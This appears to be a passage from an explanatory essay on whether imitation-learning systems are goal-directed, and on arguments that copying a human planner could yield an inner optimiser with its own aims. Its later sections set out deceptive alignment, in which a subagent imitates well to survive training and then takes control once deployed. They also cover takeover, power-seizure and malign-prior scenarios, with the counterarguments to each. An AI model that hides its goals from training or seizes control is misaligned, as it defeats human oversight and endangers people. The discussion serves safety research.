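The method was tested on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's possible goals were the balloons, while a device chose each move based on its previous move and whatever was directly in front of it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was also classified as an agent, so an agent need not be competent under this method. Triangles that ran in circles or followed walls were classified as devices, although one might say that a wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls".

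The formula uses only the actions, so a frozen imitator gets the same result as its demonstrator would for the same actions. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of consequence. They mention the network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, whose training began with human games. It can play Go well by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts much of its behavior.

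The result also depends on which explanations the observer considers. If the observer's language for devices is general enough, it can express any agent as a device by adding a fixed amount of code, and observation then cannot raise the odds in favour of an agent above a fixed limit. To weaken this effect, the paper suggests also penalising explanations that take long to compute.

In one of their trajectories, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another, as an online imitator might if its demonstrator changed her mind. Treating the triangle as an agent with a single fixed goal explained this path much worse than treating it as a device. But when the observer allowed for occasional changes of goal, treating it as an agent explained the path much better. By this definition, Shah's assistant, which drops goal X when Shah does, can still count as an agent if it rarely switches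 goals.

### Scoring a copy at a junction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compute a score instead of a probability. Their *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is the improvement in predicting a system's decisions that comes from assuming it pursues a utility function $U$, compared with assuming it chooses at random. Since a system may pursue $U$ well or badly, they consider every average utility it could attain, and for each one take the most random policy that attains it. Whichever of these policies predicts best then represents the hypothesis that the system pursues $U$. In symbols,

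$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\pi'$ ranges over those most-random policies, $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is whatever the decision directly depends on, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

Suppose the demonstrator is a mouse at a junction, with food down one of two branches, and it turns towards the food 90% of the time. Each candidate $\pi'$ turns towards the food with some probability $p$, so the score is the largest value of $0.9 \ln p + 0.1 \ln(1-p) + \ln 2$. The best $p$ is 0.9, which gives $-0.325 + 0.693 = 0.368$ nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of a mouse that turns towards the food 80% of the time, which scores 0.19.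 A mouse that always turns towards the food scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

A perfect copy of the 90% mouse also scores 0.368, because the formula uses only the policy and the environment. A slightly unfaithful copy can score higher. One that always takes the action the mouse takes most often never misses the food and scores 0.693.

Suppose the food was always on the left while the engineers were recording. One copy may have learned to turn towards the food and another to turn left, each making errors 10% of the time, as the mouse does. During training they behave identically. If the engineers then start putting the food on either side equally often, the mouse still turns towards it 90% of the time, but the copy that learned to turn left finds it only half the time, and no value of $p$ predicts that copy's turns better than a coin toss.

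| | Food always on the left | Food equally often on either side |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator, scored for reaching food | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| "Turn left" copy, scored for reaching food | 0.368 | 0 |
| Demonstrator, scored for being on the left | 0.368 | 0 |
| "Turn left" copy, scored for being on the left | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Better statistics on the training situations wouldn't have helped, because any measure computed from behaviour there gives equal results for equal behaviour. To separate the two, someone had to move the food. That intervention only tests what it changes. If the food is always in a red bowl, a copy that learned to follow red bowls still scores 0.368, so the engineers would have to move the bowl and the food separately.

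MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on the situations measured as a limitation, and suggest that computing MEG under interventions may remove it. They also warn that the score depends heavily on the choice of outcome. If the outcome is the policy's own actions and the set of utility functions is rich enough, any policy that picks definite actions gets the maximum score, as with Shah's utility recipe. They therefore allow the outcome to exclude the actions, and remark that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative.

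The best-fitting goal can also be narrower than the intended one. In a small gridworld experiment, each policy was optimal for reaching a goal region of one to four squares. Measured against the official reward, the score fell from 37.8 for one square to 16.8 for three. When an algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares. Similarly, if the commuter always parks by the north door, "reach the north door" will predict her imitator's driving better than "reach the office".

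For an imitator that takes instructions, the score depends on whether the outcome includes the instruction. If the car that Codevilla and colleagues built always obeyed, and its passenger asked for left and right equally often, it would score 0 for ending up on the left but 0.693 at every junction for ending up wherever the passenger asked. Similarly, an online imitator that reliably follows its demonstrator's current wishes scores 0 for any fixed destination and high for "whatever she wants".

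### Whether it would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. The paper criticizes the definition in *Agents and Devices*, which considers only what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that is just the right size to block a pipe. The rock's position is perfect for stopping the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't move if the pipe were wider.

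In the main example, a mouse stands on ice with one square on either side of it. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse slips the wrong way with probability 0.25. Going right therefore gets the cheese $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 70\%$ of the time. If the chance of slipping rises to 0.75, going left becomes the 70% option, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch once it is aware of the change. If a further intervention stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

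Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that a frozen RL policy is generally not an agent, but its training process is, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

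For behavioural cloning, whether the system adapts also depends on whether we count the demonstrator as part of it. Suppose roadworks change two exits of a roundabout so that the left one no longer leads to the office. The frozen program still takes the left exit, unless its inputs reveal the change and it has learned to respond. If the system includes both the training and the commuter, it adapts, because she would have driven differently and the program would have been trained on different recordings. But if we include the training and keep the old recordings, the result is the same program. RL training would respond to the failed arrivals, whereas cloning adapts only if the commuter drives differently.

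(Cloning does adapt to one kind of change. If engineers altered how the loss scores a match with the recordings, training would produce a different policy. So the training process does count as an agent, but the outcome it pursues is agreement with the recordings, not arrival at the office.)

An online imitator is harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common RL design in which an *actor* picks actions and a *critic* predicts how much reward each will bring. Their procedure changes one part of the system at a time and keeps the rest fixed. If the way actions affect the world changes but the critic's predictions don't, the actor behaves as before. They class the actor as an agent whose goal is to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic as a separate agent whose goal is to predict accurately. By the same reasoning, an online imitator that adjusts itself to match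 the commuter is an agent whose goal is to agree with her, while she is still the one who adapts to the roads. But if we treat the two as one system, that system is a single agent trying to reach the office.

The definition doesn't reliably identify which agent has a goal. When Kenton and colleagues applied their algorithm to an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one utility, it assigned all the decisions to one agent, a result they call incorrect. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition labels some variables "mechanisms" without specifying what makes them so, and that whether the same mouse counts as an agent depends on how one draws the diagram. They also prefer a graded score to a yes-or-no answer.

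### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists have long used interventions of this kind on animals. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, the field has found it useful to call an action goal-directed only if it is sensitive to changes both in whether it causes its outcome and in how much that outcome is worth. A *habit* is a response that a familiar cue triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

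*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams that changed the value of a reward. Animals first learned to press a lever for the reward. The experimenter then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea, so the animals came to dislike it. When they got the lever back, those with only moderate training pressed less. The experimenter withheld the reward during this final test so that the animals couldn't learn from it that pressing now produced something unpleasant. The test was meant to show whether they already connected the lever with the reward.

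An experimenter can instead change the causal link by giving the same reward whether or not the animal presses. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes how the animal then typically presses less, which indicates that it had learned that pressing produced the reward and updated that knowledge when the link changed.

A frozen copy of the animal would by default behave as if from habit. The nausea changed the animal, but the copy's weights are the same, so it keeps pressing. It is also unclear what spoiling the reward would mean for a copy, because cloning never gave it one. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a machine version of the experiment for agents trained by the consequences of their actions. The experimenter either sets the reward to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tells the agent that the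 outcome is now worthless. Only the announcement can be used on a pure imitator. If the imitator then stops, it may be because it was pursuing the outcome, or because the people in its training data stopped when they heard such news.

An online imitator may pass the devaluation test just by watching the demonstrator. When she stops wanting the reward, she stops pressing, and so the imitator stops too. Psychologists withhold feedback during the test, and withholding the demonstrator's behaviour in the same way would rule this out. But it would also turn the online imitator into a frozen one until the test ends. Running the test both with and without her behaviour visible would be more informative, because if the imitator stops only when it can see her stop, its apparent goal depends on hers.

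An agent that fails the test may still have a goal. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if the experimenter hasn't spoiled the outcome thoroughly enough. An animal that still quite likes the food has a reason to keep pressing. Similarly, an imitator may continue because it didn't understand the announcement. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* also reports five experiments in which extensive training failed to induce habits in people, so an action may not be a habit even if the system has practised it many times.

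### Looking for a goal inside

Mechanistic definitions require a system to contain a goal as well as act as if it had one. In neuroscience, *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* requires an agent to know what its actions cause, and to select and regulate its behaviour using an internal representation of the outcome it desires. This definition would count some imitators as goal-directed and exclude others that behave identically, such as a table of the commuter's responses.

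To look for such a representation, researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to read some piece of information from a network's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes with behavioural tests, partly because a system that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. But an imitator might represent the office only because doing so helped it predict the commuter, and a successful probe wouldn't show that the representation affects the steering. To test that, researchers would have to change the representation, say from the old office to the new one, and see whether the car goes somewhere else. For an online imitator, they could also check whether the represented destination changes when the commuter's does.

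Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that a probe would find a goal if there was one, because different internal arrangements can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probing in general, because the probes were given raw weights instead of activations. The weights must also have contained the information, since running a network on examples of both tasks would normally reveal which one it had learned.

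A more troubling example comes from a study of mice whose neurons tracked how far the animal had got through a task, without needing to represent the goal explicitly. An imitator organised this way might reliably get to the office without storing a destination that a probe could find.

### Whether the observer decides the answer

Rajcic and Søgaard's main argument against all these methods is that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a system fits the formal model someone chose for it.

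Part of their case consists of situations in which MEG seems to go wrong. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random works as well as any other way of pursuing cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so again no behaviour is better than any other. MEG is 0 in both. These cases do little damage to the measure, because MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides. A score of 0 therefore means that the situation provides no evidence about what the mouse wants. Our copies at the junction were in a similar position while the food stayed on the left, but their score was misleadingly high.

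The objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. One can always describe a goal more finely, and the formalism doesn't determine where to stop. A defender of measurement can reply that if two descriptions predict different behaviour in some situation, an experimenter can try to create that situation, for example by offering the mouse bread, and that if they never do, the choice between them makes no difference to what the mouse will do. In practice nobody can run all the experiments, so a measurement can eliminate some candidate goals but will always leave others.

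The defender can also accept that the answer is relative. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative, and Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame, meaning the variables in the model. But a car's speed is also relative to a frame without being a matter of opinion. Whether the copy turns left when the food is on the right doesn't depend on the observer, and two observers who agree on the variables, the situations and the candidate goals will compute the same MEG.

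Some of the criticism has prompted better measurement. When a definition compares a system's behaviour with the best possible behaviour, a system that lacks ability can appear indifferent to the goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues first estimate what a system can do, then measure how fully it uses those abilities on a task. Rajcic and Søgaard agree that this could in theory deal with several of their problem cases.

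They also point out that the standard causal models assume a single agent in an otherwise passive world. When two mice compete for the cheese, what each should do depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a problem for online imitators. If the commuter watches the program and changes her driving to teach it, each influences the other, and a score that treats her as passive could be badly wrong.

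The two sides are fairly close. Rajcic and Søgaard can accept the measures as practical tools if users state the assumptions, and they don't claim that the measures are fundamentally misguided. They recommend observing systems in realistic simulations under varying constraints, where an experimenter could easily move the food.

| Definition | What decides the matter | Frozen imitator | Online imitator |
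|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance, as calculated by Orseau and colleagues | Whether a goal explains its actions better than a fixed rule does | Same result as the demonstrator for the same actions | Can be an agent, if the observer allows for changes of goal |
| Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MacDermott and colleagues) | How much better a goal predicts its decisions than chance does | A perfect copy scores the same as the demonstrator in training, but may score 0 elsewhere | Can score high for "whatever she wants" and 0 for any fixed destination |
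| Causal definition (Kenton and colleagues), imitator alone | Whether it would adapt if its actions had different effects | Generally not an agent, unless it has learned to respond to news of the change | An agent whose goal is to agree with the demonstrator |
| Causal definition, with training and demonstrator included | The same | Part of an agent | Part of an agent |
| Habit test | Whether the action weakens when its outcome loses value or no longer depends on it | Habit by default, though it may have copied the right response | May pass while it can see the demonstrator, and fail when it can't |
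| Mechanistic definition | Whether a represented outcome drives its choices | Depends on what training built | Depends on what training built, and on whether the represented outcome changes with hers |

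## Arguments that copying a planner produces a planner with its own aims

A network that accurately predicts what the commuter does under many different bridge closures may have learned something like planning, but it may not plan for the same things she does. Several writers have argued that training an imitator could create an inner optimiser (a part of the network that searches) with an objective that no human has.

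### Planning without the human's limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger (2019) argues that if a flexible model is trained to imitate human decisions, and training favours simple explanations, the model should learn a good approximation of the process behind those decisions, which involves planning. Because the approximation won't be exact, the result may be a planner with instrumental subgoals and aims that conflict with ours. In his example, a person plans only so far ahead, or cares about things only up to a point, and the model learns a version of her planning without that limit.

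A commuter who wants to be at her desk by nine leaves early when it snows, but she doesn't campaign against roadworks that the council has tentatively planned for ten years from now. A planner that cared equally about every morning for the next forty years might campaign against them, even though its drive to work today would look much like hers.

In the discussion of his post, Krueger clarified that he was worried a small mistake of this kind could produce a superhuman planner, rather than a less dangerous one of roughly human ability, because superhuman planning may be simpler to describe. For example, "Do whatever best achieves X" is a shorter rule than "do what a tired person who half remembers the side streets would do to achieve X". He was unsure how serious the problem was, noting that mistakes in imitation might be fairly harmless and that designers could use only models that can't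 plan.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation against this argument and five others. Their main argument is that an imitator that took control of humanity and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell from one. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Advanced imitators will probably imitate well, so they probably won't take control and let everyone die. Training pushes them towards being indistinguishable from humans, which is a safe target, and anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain carefully how training could miss that target by so much.

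One reply to Krueger is that an imitator clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. If optimal planning includes taking over the world just to be sure of success, no human has ever planned optimally. Even very thorough human work, such as making ever smaller chips, is easy to distinguish from such planning.

Simplicity gives the unlimited-planner hypothesis a fixed head start, which may not be enough as evidence accumulates. A Bayesian learner with a simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "plans without limits" is 100 bits shorter than "plans like a human". It then starts with odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 in its favour, or about $10^{30}$ to 1. Suppose also that whenever the two hypotheses disagree, the recorded action has a probability of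 0.5 under the human-like one and 0.05 under the unlimited one. Each such action divides the odds by 10, so the human-like hypothesis is ahead after 31 of them and leads by nearly 8 billion to 1 after 40.

But this evidence accumulates only where the two planners would act differently. An unlimited planner with only pedals and a steering wheel can do little except drive to work, so a year of dashboard recordings might not rule it out. The missed exits are evidence against a perfect planner, but not against an unlimited one that has occasional lapses. If engineers then gave the same network an email account, the difference between the planners could matter a great deal.

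Cohen and Hutter answer that a model of the whole dataset would be cumbersome if it had people planning as people do in most contexts but optimally in a few special ones. This is persuasive for an imitator trained on a wide range of human behaviour, but much less so for one trained on a single narrow task.

Krueger thought a commenter's Bayesian point was a very good argument, but he pictured the learner as a deep neural network, which often seems to learn a general idea before its exceptions. Such a network might learn that people plan before it learned how limited their planning is, and would be dangerous in between. In plain behavioural cloning, though, a half-trained network only predicts recorded actions and doesn't control anything. The unlimited planner would do harm only if someone deployed it too early or if it somehow survived the rest of training. The risk is greater with an online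 imitator, which acts while it is still learning.

### Choosing what to think about

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) discusses a different kind of system, an "oracle" that only answers questions. People often suggested to him that such an AI wouldn't need goals. He replied that it "needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it has to choose what information to acquire and find a good answer among an enormous number of bad ones.

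Cohen and Hutter restate this as an argument about imitators. Predicting a person well sometimes requires deciding where to direct attention. The part of the network that makes those decisions, which they call the *subagent*, must have a goal, namely accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over all available resources, and more computers would help with prediction, so the subagent will try to take control.

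One objection is that wanting control makes most sense for long-term goals, and accurate prediction is a very short-term goal. Gaining control over the world wouldn't help a network predict a commuter's next press of the pedal within a tenth of a second.

Their main reply is that the subagent should believe its choices affect only the calculation it belongs to, which ends when the prediction comes out. It would then have no reason to look for a way to affect the outside world. On a more complex model, its choices also change the state of a physical computer on Earth, and might affect the outside world that way. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect on its surroundings until it is finished. By Occam's razor, the subagent should therefore adopt the simpler model.

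Cohen and Hutter argue that the larger model adds complexity, even though the subagent must already understand the Earth, including the computer on it, to predict humans. To compare its options, the subagent has to work out what would follow from choices it won't make, but the facts about the Earth include only the choices it does make. It therefore needs an additional rule that connects its options to the state of one particular machine, and this rule always makes the model more complicated.

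The model with the extra rule does seem more complicated, but the argument includes no estimate of how much more, and the amount matters here. The two models agree about everything that happens in training, so more data can't separate them as it separated the human-like planner from the unlimited one. If the extra rule takes 20 bits to describe, the simple model stays about a million times more probable, however long training goes on. If it takes 3 bits, the simple model is only 8 times more probable. An imitator trained on text learns a good deal about data centres and about programs that predict text, so it might need only a few bits to describe the rule.

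The reply also applies better to cloning than to online imitation. In cloning, the next situation in the recordings is the same whatever the network predicted. An online imitator that drives the car has evidence that its outputs affect what it sees next. But a subagent whose aims concern only the current prediction has no reason to use this evidence. The argument requires a subagent whose aims also concern later predictions, and it is unclear why one would develop if training scores each prediction separately.

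### The ability to plan as a component

In a 2023 tweet that Cohen and Hutter cite, Yudkowsky argued that if a system can simulate a human doing means-end reasoning (working out which actions would bring about a goal), it must contain the ability to do that reasoning. Wei Dai had made much the same point about an imitator that copes with new situations. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the rest of the argument, the component that does this reasoning then discovers that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, so it takes control.

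One reply to this argument is that its conclusion requires a kind of reasoning people don't do. People plan fairly well but a bit lazily, and an imitator might have to simulate that kind of planning. Anyone who thinks it would also help the imitator to simulate a planner that uses every resource in reach has to explain how that would improve predictions about people.

They also think the argument contains a more basic mistake. A planning component takes a goal, a list of available actions, and an account of what those actions do, and it returns a plan. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the available actions are keystrokes, the component returns keystrokes that would send certain emails and draw on a certain bank account, but no computers get made unless something types those keystrokes. The component could take control by itself only if its available actions included writing values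 into the memory of the machine it runs on. A network imitating a human gives the component the human's options, which don't include writing to that memory.

In a working imitator, however, engineers connect the output to the car, so the plan does get carried out. The reply therefore gives good reason to doubt that a component would pursue its own ends, but the imitator as a whole could still carry out human plans for human ends.

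Cohen and Hutter also assume that roughly human-level planning is enough to predict humans. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a person can be much harder than being one. Someone making up nonsense words can choose any word, but a system that predicts the next one has to model what is going on in that person's mind. The internet probably contains a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a system that predicts the primes has to factorise the product. News stories report events that perhaps nobody was clever enough to foresee. So a text predictor can keep lowering its loss after it passes human ability.

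Some readers objected that we can't infer much about what a particular network will achieve from the best possible loss. But even if networks do surpass human ability in this way, the examples require superhuman inference, not superhuman planning to change the world, and factorising a number doesn't involve wanting anything. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows you well enough to foresee your mistakes and make them when she plays you. She needn't be as error-prone as you are. Her extra intelligence becomes a danger only if she has aims of her own and is waiting for the performance to end.

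### A planner that imitates in order to survive training

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described something similar for trained networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They called it deceptive alignment and said only that it might happen. Cohen and Hutter say the paper's examples concern reinforcement learning, though Hubinger holds that the point applies to any kind of machine learning. So Cohen and Hutter wrote a version of the argument about imitators, then replied to it.

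In one version of this argument, two networks fit the recordings equally well. One predicts what the human would do and outputs that. The other contains a subagent with its own goal, which knows that it is in training and imitates well because imitating badly would change its weights. After training, when engineers deploy the network, the subagent takes control to pursue its goal.

Cohen and Hutter doubt that a subagent would acquire the beliefs this requires. Any subagent exists only because it helps the network predict people, which doesn't require modeling a world that continues after the next weight update. It would also have to regard the network that people eventually use as itself. Physics doesn't determine what counts as "itself", and planning programs already work well without an answer to that question.

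An imitator of human text would probably know some of this anyway, since people write about how AI systems are trained and deployed. But knowing that deployment comes later doesn't give a subagent a reason to care about it, and Cohen and Hutter can fairly ask where that reason would come from.

Cohen and Hutter's other reply is that training would gradually eliminate the subagent. The deceptive network must contain a part that works out what the human would do, which they call the *subimitator*. During training, the subagent affects the output only by approving what the subimitator produces. A constant "yes" would do the same job, and the network would imitate better if it used the subagent's weights to spot exceptions or plausible alternatives. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, should therefore turn the subagent into something more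 useful. They argue that the subagent can't prevent this because it can only approve or not approve, which doesn't give it enough control to cancel the adjustments to all its weights.

It may not have to. Suppose the subimitator gives the recorded action a probability $h$, and the subagent multiplies this by its degree of approval $g$, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the network computes $g$ from a score $z$ using a standard S-shaped function. The loss on that action, and its slope with respect to the score, are then

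$$L = -\log g - \log h, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = -(1-g).$$

The slope measures how strongly training pushes on the score. Its size is 0.1 when approval is 0.9 and 0.0001 when approval is 0.9999. So when a subagent's approval is close to 1, training puts almost no pressure on it through that approval, even if it controls nothing.

Another pressure is weight decay, which engineers often use and which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If it removes one part in 100,000 each time, a weight that nothing restores falls to about 5% of its original size after 300,000 steps. When the approval score starts to fall, the loss pushes it back up, but a constant added to the score does this just as well as the subagent's deliberation does. Cohen and Hutter could easily be right about the eventual outcome, but how long it takes depends on how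 the engineers built and trained the network.

They say this reply isn't a knockdown argument, and they put much more credence in arguments that don't depend on the network's architecture, because nobody knows exactly what future AI will look like. In some architectures the same weights do several jobs, so the subagent and the subimitator may overlap. They compare this to a network that has learned to name both the subject of an image and the artist in an audio file. If engineers stop training it on audio, it will gradually lose the ability to name artists as the shared weights specialise in images. They expect a subagent's unused abilities to fade in the same way.

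The comparison works less well for planning. An imitator that predicts people by planning uses its planner constantly, so training would maintain it. Only the subagent's separate goal and its check for when to act on that goal would go unused, and these might need few weights. If imitators contain planners because people who plan are hard to predict otherwise, this overlap is likely, and the reply is weakest there. Only experiments on trained networks can show whether imitators contain planners.

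### Hostile hypotheses and a fictional character

Paul Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an idealised predictor that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of its data. Some programs simulate whole universes, and according to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* many of these will contain agents who want to influence the predictor. The agents could broadcast data that matches human behaviour, then insert a well-timed "mistake" that gives them power in our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agents would have to choose our world at random from the worlds worth exploiting, and that a simpler explanation is that the data comes directly from such a world. In the discussion of Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), Christiano answered that the agents could make their broadcasts much easier to pick out than an ordinary camera on Earth, and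 Cohen objected that they couldn't know how the predictor reads data from their universe. Christiano and Cohen didn't settle this. Real networks don't run through every program, however, and Christiano thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the advanced AI that people will actually build.

Gwern Branwen makes his argument in a 2022 short story, in which a network that imitates human text comes to treat its own recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. It continues the story as such stories usually go, with the AI taking over. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone deliberately sets it up. Even then, they argue, the network would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows how to take over the world by writing a story, even in a document connected to the internet. This reply is convincing about world takeover but less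 so about smaller crimes, because many authors could write a believable blackmail letter.

### People with overwhelming power

Cohen and Hutter's main argument starts from the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. In 2024, one critic of the preprint accepted its conclusion but objected that nobody has been able to gain such control, so we have no data on what people would do if they suddenly could. A defender of the paper replied that most people stop wanting more wealth at some point, and that hardly anyone would want human extinction, since no one would be left to admire them. The critic said they would be surprised if fewer than one in ten people would take ten trillion dollars without others' consent, given the chance to get away with it.

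The objection defeats the first half of the argument but not the second. We can be fairly confident that very few people would accept human extinction even if they had total control, although we haven't seen anyone in that position. But we lose any assurance against tyranny. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to offer that assurance, since their paper is about extinction, but a reader who hears that imitation is "safe" may well assume it.

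Accurate imitation can also make rare behaviour likely over many runs. Suppose one person in a hundred would seize overwhelming power if offered it, and an imitator trained on many people reproduces this rate. If engineers run it 100 times, each time imitating a randomly chosen person who has the opportunity, the chance that it seizes power at least once is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. We don't know the real rate. Whoever chooses the demonstrators can lower it, provided they can tell in advance who would abuse the power.

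The critic thought imitators were safe because they are unlikely to have godlike powers. That is true of a single imitator working at human speed. But engineers can make thousands of copies of a program and run them much faster than a person thinks, and together the copies might do what no individual human has managed. The critic admitted that relying on an AI's weakness is unsound in the long run.

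### Situations without recordings

The argument from indistinguishability also assumes that the imitator stays accurate in situations the recordings don't cover, but training compares it with the demonstrator only in situations she faced. For example, the "turn left" copy of the mouse imitated it perfectly until someone moved the food.

Some inaccuracy is harmless. Suppose the imitator has a one in a thousand chance, at each step, of doing something the human never would, and that taking over the world requires ten particular such steps in a row. If the errors are independent, each attempt has at most a $10^{-30}$ chance of success. Errors with a common cause, such as an inner planner with the wrong goal, are dangerous because they could all favor the same outcome. So this part of the argument also depends on how likely training is to produce such a planner.

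Small inaccuracies in an imitator become more serious when another system can search for them. A common safeguard in reinforcement learning is to penalize the agent for departing from a trusted policy. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that this penalty doesn't reliably control an advanced agent when the trusted policy is a Bayesian imitator of a human. In unfamiliar situations the imitator is uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions that the human would never take.

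Suppose the imitator gives such an action a probability of 0.001. Acting alone, it takes the action about once in a thousand times. An RL agent can choose the action every time, with a penalty for each choice proportional to $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. If the penalty is one unit of reward per unit of divergence, the action is worth taking whenever it brings more than 6.9 extra units of reward. An imitator's safety therefore needn't carry over to a more capable system that is only required to stay close to it. This isn't evidence against pure imitation, since a pure imitator needn't search for these gaps. Cohen and colleagues propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, and there are mathematical results about how well such imitators perform.

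The argument from indistinguishability also assumes that the imitator is trained only to imitate. People keep learning for weeks and months, and critics of imitation doubt that it can reproduce this. If engineers add reinforcement learning so that the system can keep improving, the argument no longer applies. In one critic's example, a Pac-Man program starts by imitating players who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind once further training rewards it for its score.

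### A safe imitator can still have goals

Cohen and Hutter argue that imitators are probably safe, not that they have no goals. They are willing to suppose that an imitator contains a subagent that directs attention towards accurate predictions, and a component that plans as humans do. They deny only that these would lead the imitator to take over the world and let humanity die out.

In the discussion of Krueger's post, the commenter who made the Bayesian point also suggested that the purpose of imitating humans is to produce an inner optimiser that is weak, conservative, lazy and sensitive to its own impact, because humans are like that. He thought something would have gone very wrong if training didn't produce an inner optimiser. He and Krueger agreed that a good imitator would probably contain a planner, but disagreed about how closely it would resemble a human one.

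Their main argument, that an advanced imitator will be hard to tell from a human, even gives us a reason to expect goal-directed behaviour. If so, the imitator will score about the same as the human on measures of goal-directedness based only on behaviour, such as the one MacDermott and colleagues devised. An imitator that drove to the old office after the commuter's firm had moved would fail the test for goals, but it would also be easy to tell from her.

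The training objective doesn't settle whether an imitating agent has its own goals. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that at the level where a language model is only predicting the next word, a human is only predicting what she will sense next. Describing a commuter at that level would leave out her goal of getting to work, but she would still take another route if a bridge were closed.

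## What has been proved about imitators

Cohen and Hutter's case for the safety of imitation depends on the imitator staying close to its demonstrator. Researchers have proved theorems about how far an imitator can stray, and about what any agent must know to succeed at many tasks. Goals don't appear in most of these theorems, so it takes some work to see what the theorems imply about them.

### How mistakes add up

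Suppose a cloned driving program picks the wrong action in 1% of the situations that arise when the commuter drives. Over a drive of 100 steps, the program may average more than one mistake, because a single mistake may lead to an unfamiliar situation, which the 1% figure doesn't cover.

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much harm this can do. Write $T$ for the number of steps, $\epsilon$ for the program's average error rate in the demonstrator's situations, and $J$ for the expected total cost of a drive in which each step costs between 0 and 1. They proved that

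$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The program goes wrong at some point with probability at most $T\epsilon$, and this can spoil at most $T$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most $T^2\epsilon$. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 100, which is every step of the drive.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* explains that no better bound holds in general. In the worst case, a program always gets the first action wrong and would get the other 99 right if it were still on the road. Its average error is 1%, but it spends the whole drive in the ditch. In a milder case, a program has a 1% chance of error at each step and stays in the ditch after its first error, so it spends about 37 of the 100 steps there on average.

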